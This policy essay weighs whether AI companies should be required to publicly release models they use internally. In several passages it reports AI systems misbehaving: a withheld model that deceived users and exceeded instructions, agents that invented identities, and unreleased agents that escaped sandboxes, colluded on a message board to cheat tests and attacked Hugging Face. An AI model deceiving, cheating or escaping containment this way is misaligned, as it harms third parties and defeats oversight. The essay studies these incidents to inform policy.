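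Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, but a company's financial interest does not always favor release. Selling a model brings in revenue now, while keeping it internal saves the work of preparing it for customers and may help the company build a better one sooner.

### The canceled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior. It had planned to offer the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

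Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. These faults are worse together because a model that exceeds its instructions can do damage and then hide it by deceiving people.

The UK AI Security Institute had just reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, the version customers already had, carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and invented identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to recognize that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI therefore seems to have decided what to release by judging how much misbehavior was too much.

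In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company made it alone. Some users had responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and a competitor under the same pressure might choose differently.

OpenAI canceled the release but said it would build later versions of GPT-6 from the same trained base model while it worked on the faults. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, fifty days after confirming the cancellation.

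OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better professional work, coding and computer use at lower cost. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026), OpenAI also tightened the cyber safeguards and said they might interfere with some security research. These safeguards limit what customers can do with the model, but they don't stop a deceptive model from deceiving people. The parts of OpenAI's system card on deception and on the model's use inside the company are more relevant here.

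To show that it had fixed the faults, OpenAI would need to compare GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the tests GPT-6.1 failed. It would also need tests it had not used during the repair, because training can teach a model to pass a familiar test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Customers cannot make this comparison, since OpenAI never sold GPT-6.1.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with testing them. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

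OpenAI had been testing the models as agents, which work through a task on their own, in separate sandboxes meant to isolate them from other systems. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarizes outside investigators' findings. About 1,200 agents cooperated through a message board to try to cheat on their test, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI missed several chances to notice, the earliest in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board.

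Anthropic has had similar failures. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks write in *AISN #79* (2026) that agents from both companies had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

Keeping a model unreleased reduces the number of people who can misuse it. But a company can run thousands of copies at once, and nobody outside it can see what those copies are doing. The Hugging Face attack did not require a malicious customer or a jailbreak.

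A rule requiring public release would not have prevented the attack either, because developers have to test models before they release them. Better isolation or a faster response to the warning in May might have. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes different protections for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and defenses against misuse and misalignment once customers have access. The division is sensible, but sandboxes had failed in July. OpenAI could make the plan more convincing by letting outside testers try to break out of the new sandboxes and publishing the results.

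### How far internal models are ahead

On one measure, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one between late February and late September 2026. Jacob Brinton calculated this gap day by day in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, using a chart from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The gap rises to 5.4 points if the calculation accounts for the weeks when Fable 5 was off the market.

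The points come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the general capability index described earlier. A point does not represent a fixed percentage of tasks or amount of time. A five-point gap could mean a large difference in scores on a test of medium difficulty and almost none on a test that is easy for both models. For comparison, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were less than 1 point apart in July.

The gap in points depends on how long the public waits and how fast models improve:

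gap in points = months of delay × points gained per month

Suppose the best models gain 1 point a month. A 5-point gap then means the public is five months behind. If progress doubles to 2 points a month, the same gap equals only two and a half months, and a five-month delay would leave the public 10 points behind.

METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thought that AI's own work on AI research probably explained most of the acceleration. If the acceleration continues, a company that always takes the same time to release a model will leave the public further and further behind.

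Brinton's figure is a rough guide. METR's chart dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so the gap would be larger if a smaller group had the model earlier. But Anthropic's vetted partners had Mythos Preview from April, so part of the gap probably reflects restricted access rather than purely internal use. The index also does not measure how safely a model behaves.

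Outsiders can check only some of the evidence behind METR's wider conclusions. METR could publish its main findings about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions, and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

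A simpler measure is the time between internal and public access. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24 and released Fable 5, its first public model of that class, on June 9, 105 days later.

### Proposals to limit internal use

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, describes it in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) as a waiting period during which a company may not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. He supports the idea but wants the public to have the model during the wait. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models in their internal research.

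| Proposal | Wait before a new model may help build a stronger one | Public release required? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first, possibly much longer later | No |
| Anthropic's voluntary experiment | 14 days after training | No |
| Patel | At least 90 days of public use | Yes |
| Brinton | Until public release | Yes |

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes the waiting period as one of five principles for legislation. Another would place outside evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, which could provide some scrutiny without a public release. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. It is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

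Patel would let companies delay a model's release while they build classifiers and other safeguards, and the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research. Under his rule, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable had also been available to the public. A public model with safeguards would therefore count as a release of the restricted one.

### How much a waiting period would slow development

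A waiting period delays a company by less than its full length, because researchers can keep working with older models. Suppose a company needs *A* days to build its next model with an older model's help, and *B* days with the newest model's help. If it has to wait *w* days before it can use the newest model, it finishes *w*/*A* of the work during the wait. The delay is then:

delay = *w* × (1 − *B*/*A*)

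If *A* is 100 days and *B* is 60, the results are:

| Waiting period | Time to build the next model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | None |
| 14 days | 65.6 days | 5.6 days |
| 60 days | 84 days | 24 days |
| 90 days | 96 days | 36 days |

The delay gets closer to the full waiting period as the newest model becomes more helpful. The rule would therefore slow companies most when AI is speeding up research most, which is when Amodei wants a limit.

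Anthropic's 14-day wait would still make little difference. Häggström (2026) dismisses the promise as inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, even on the optimistic assumption that the dangerous stage of self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a first small step, and it may be useful for learning how to apply such a rule.

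Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and favors pausing AI research and seeking an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right about the time needed, the waiting periods in the table are all far too short.

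Patel's rule would have constrained Anthropic in 2026. Fable 5 launched on June 9 but was off the market from June 12 to July 1. If only days on the market counted, it would have reached 90 days around September 26. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, so under the rule it could not have used Mythos 5 to help build them. The company might reply that these were upgrades, not successors, so a law would have to define which new models count as successors.

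Regulators would also need a way to catch violations. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log all their computing work, including which model they used and whether the work was research or service to customers. An auditor could then look for a new model in research jobs before its waiting period had ended. They warn that basic logs would not be robust enough against cheating, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That may be good enough for measuring how much computing power goes to research, but it is less reassuring for enforcing a waiting period, because a few conversations about research strategy use very little computing power and could still help build the next model.

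### The case for requiring public release

Public use would expose a model to far more people and situations than internal testing can. Customers and outside researchers could report deceptive or reckless behavior before the model helped shape its successor, and the company could correct that behavior. Patel considers this chance to improve alignment through experience one of the main benefits of his rule.

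His proposal weakens this benefit by letting the public version refuse to help with frontier AI research. Users would learn how the model behaves in programming, law or medicine, but little about how it behaves when it helps train another model. Embedded evaluators could learn about that because they can watch the company's own research.

Release would also show the public and governments what AI can do. If the strongest models stay inside the company, lawmakers have to make rules for abilities they have not seen. Brinton wants people at least to be able to witness an intelligence explosion, if one happens, and thinks hidden progress makes the race between AI companies worse. A company that can't see its rivals' best models may assume it is further behind than it is.

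The other concern is power. If one company alone can use a model that greatly speeds up research, its lead can grow without outsiders noticing. Patel expects companies to become less willing to share such models, because preparing them for customers takes effort that could go into research and each release might provoke the public or the government. A release requirement would counter that, although a public version that refused to help with AI research would still leave the most valuable use to the company alone.

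Patel also argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public is too dangerous to use in building its successor. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, he doubts they could catch a group of agents corrupting the next model's training data.

This argument is convincing when the developer withholds a model because of how it behaves. The deception that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 would be at least as worrying when the company's own researchers used the model as when customers did. The argument is weaker when the developer is worried about misuse. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because outsiders might use it to attack computer systems, and its own engineers have much less reason to try. Public safeguards also have to withstand months of jailbreak attempts, which most staff will never make.

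### The case against requiring public release

Misuse is the most serious objection. Even a well-behaved model can help an attacker who gets past its safeguards, and a rule that made release a condition for research would expose the public to that risk sooner. Companies could delay release until their safeguards were strong enough, as Patel allows, but nobody knows whether that would take weeks or years for the strongest models.

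Other developers could also copy some of a public model's abilities by training on its answers. If the model refused AI research requests, a rival could not use it directly to speed up its own research, but could still collect its answers to ordinary programming and mathematics questions. A rule meant to slow the leading companies might therefore help others catch up, including companies in countries where the rule did not apply.

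The rule would also give companies a new reason to release models too early. Under Patel's version, every extra week of safety testing before launch would delay the company's own use of the model for research. To reduce this pressure, lawmakers could start the 90 days when independent testers receive the finished model, and require the company to pass their tests before the public release.

A company might instead release a model that was public in name only, with a very high price, tight limits on use or classifiers that blocked most serious work. Fable 5's early block on biology, for example, kept the public from learning much about its abilities in that field. A law would have to specify how much of the model's ability ordinary users must be able to use.

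Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by basing the rule on why the developer is withholding the model. If the model deceives people or ignores limits, the company should not use it to build a successor, whether or not customers have it. If the model behaves well but outsiders could misuse it, embedded evaluators could examine it during a waiting period, and the company would not have to put it on sale. The evaluators would have to decide which case applies, because a company that wanted to keep using its best model would have a reason to claim it was withholding the model to prevent misuse.
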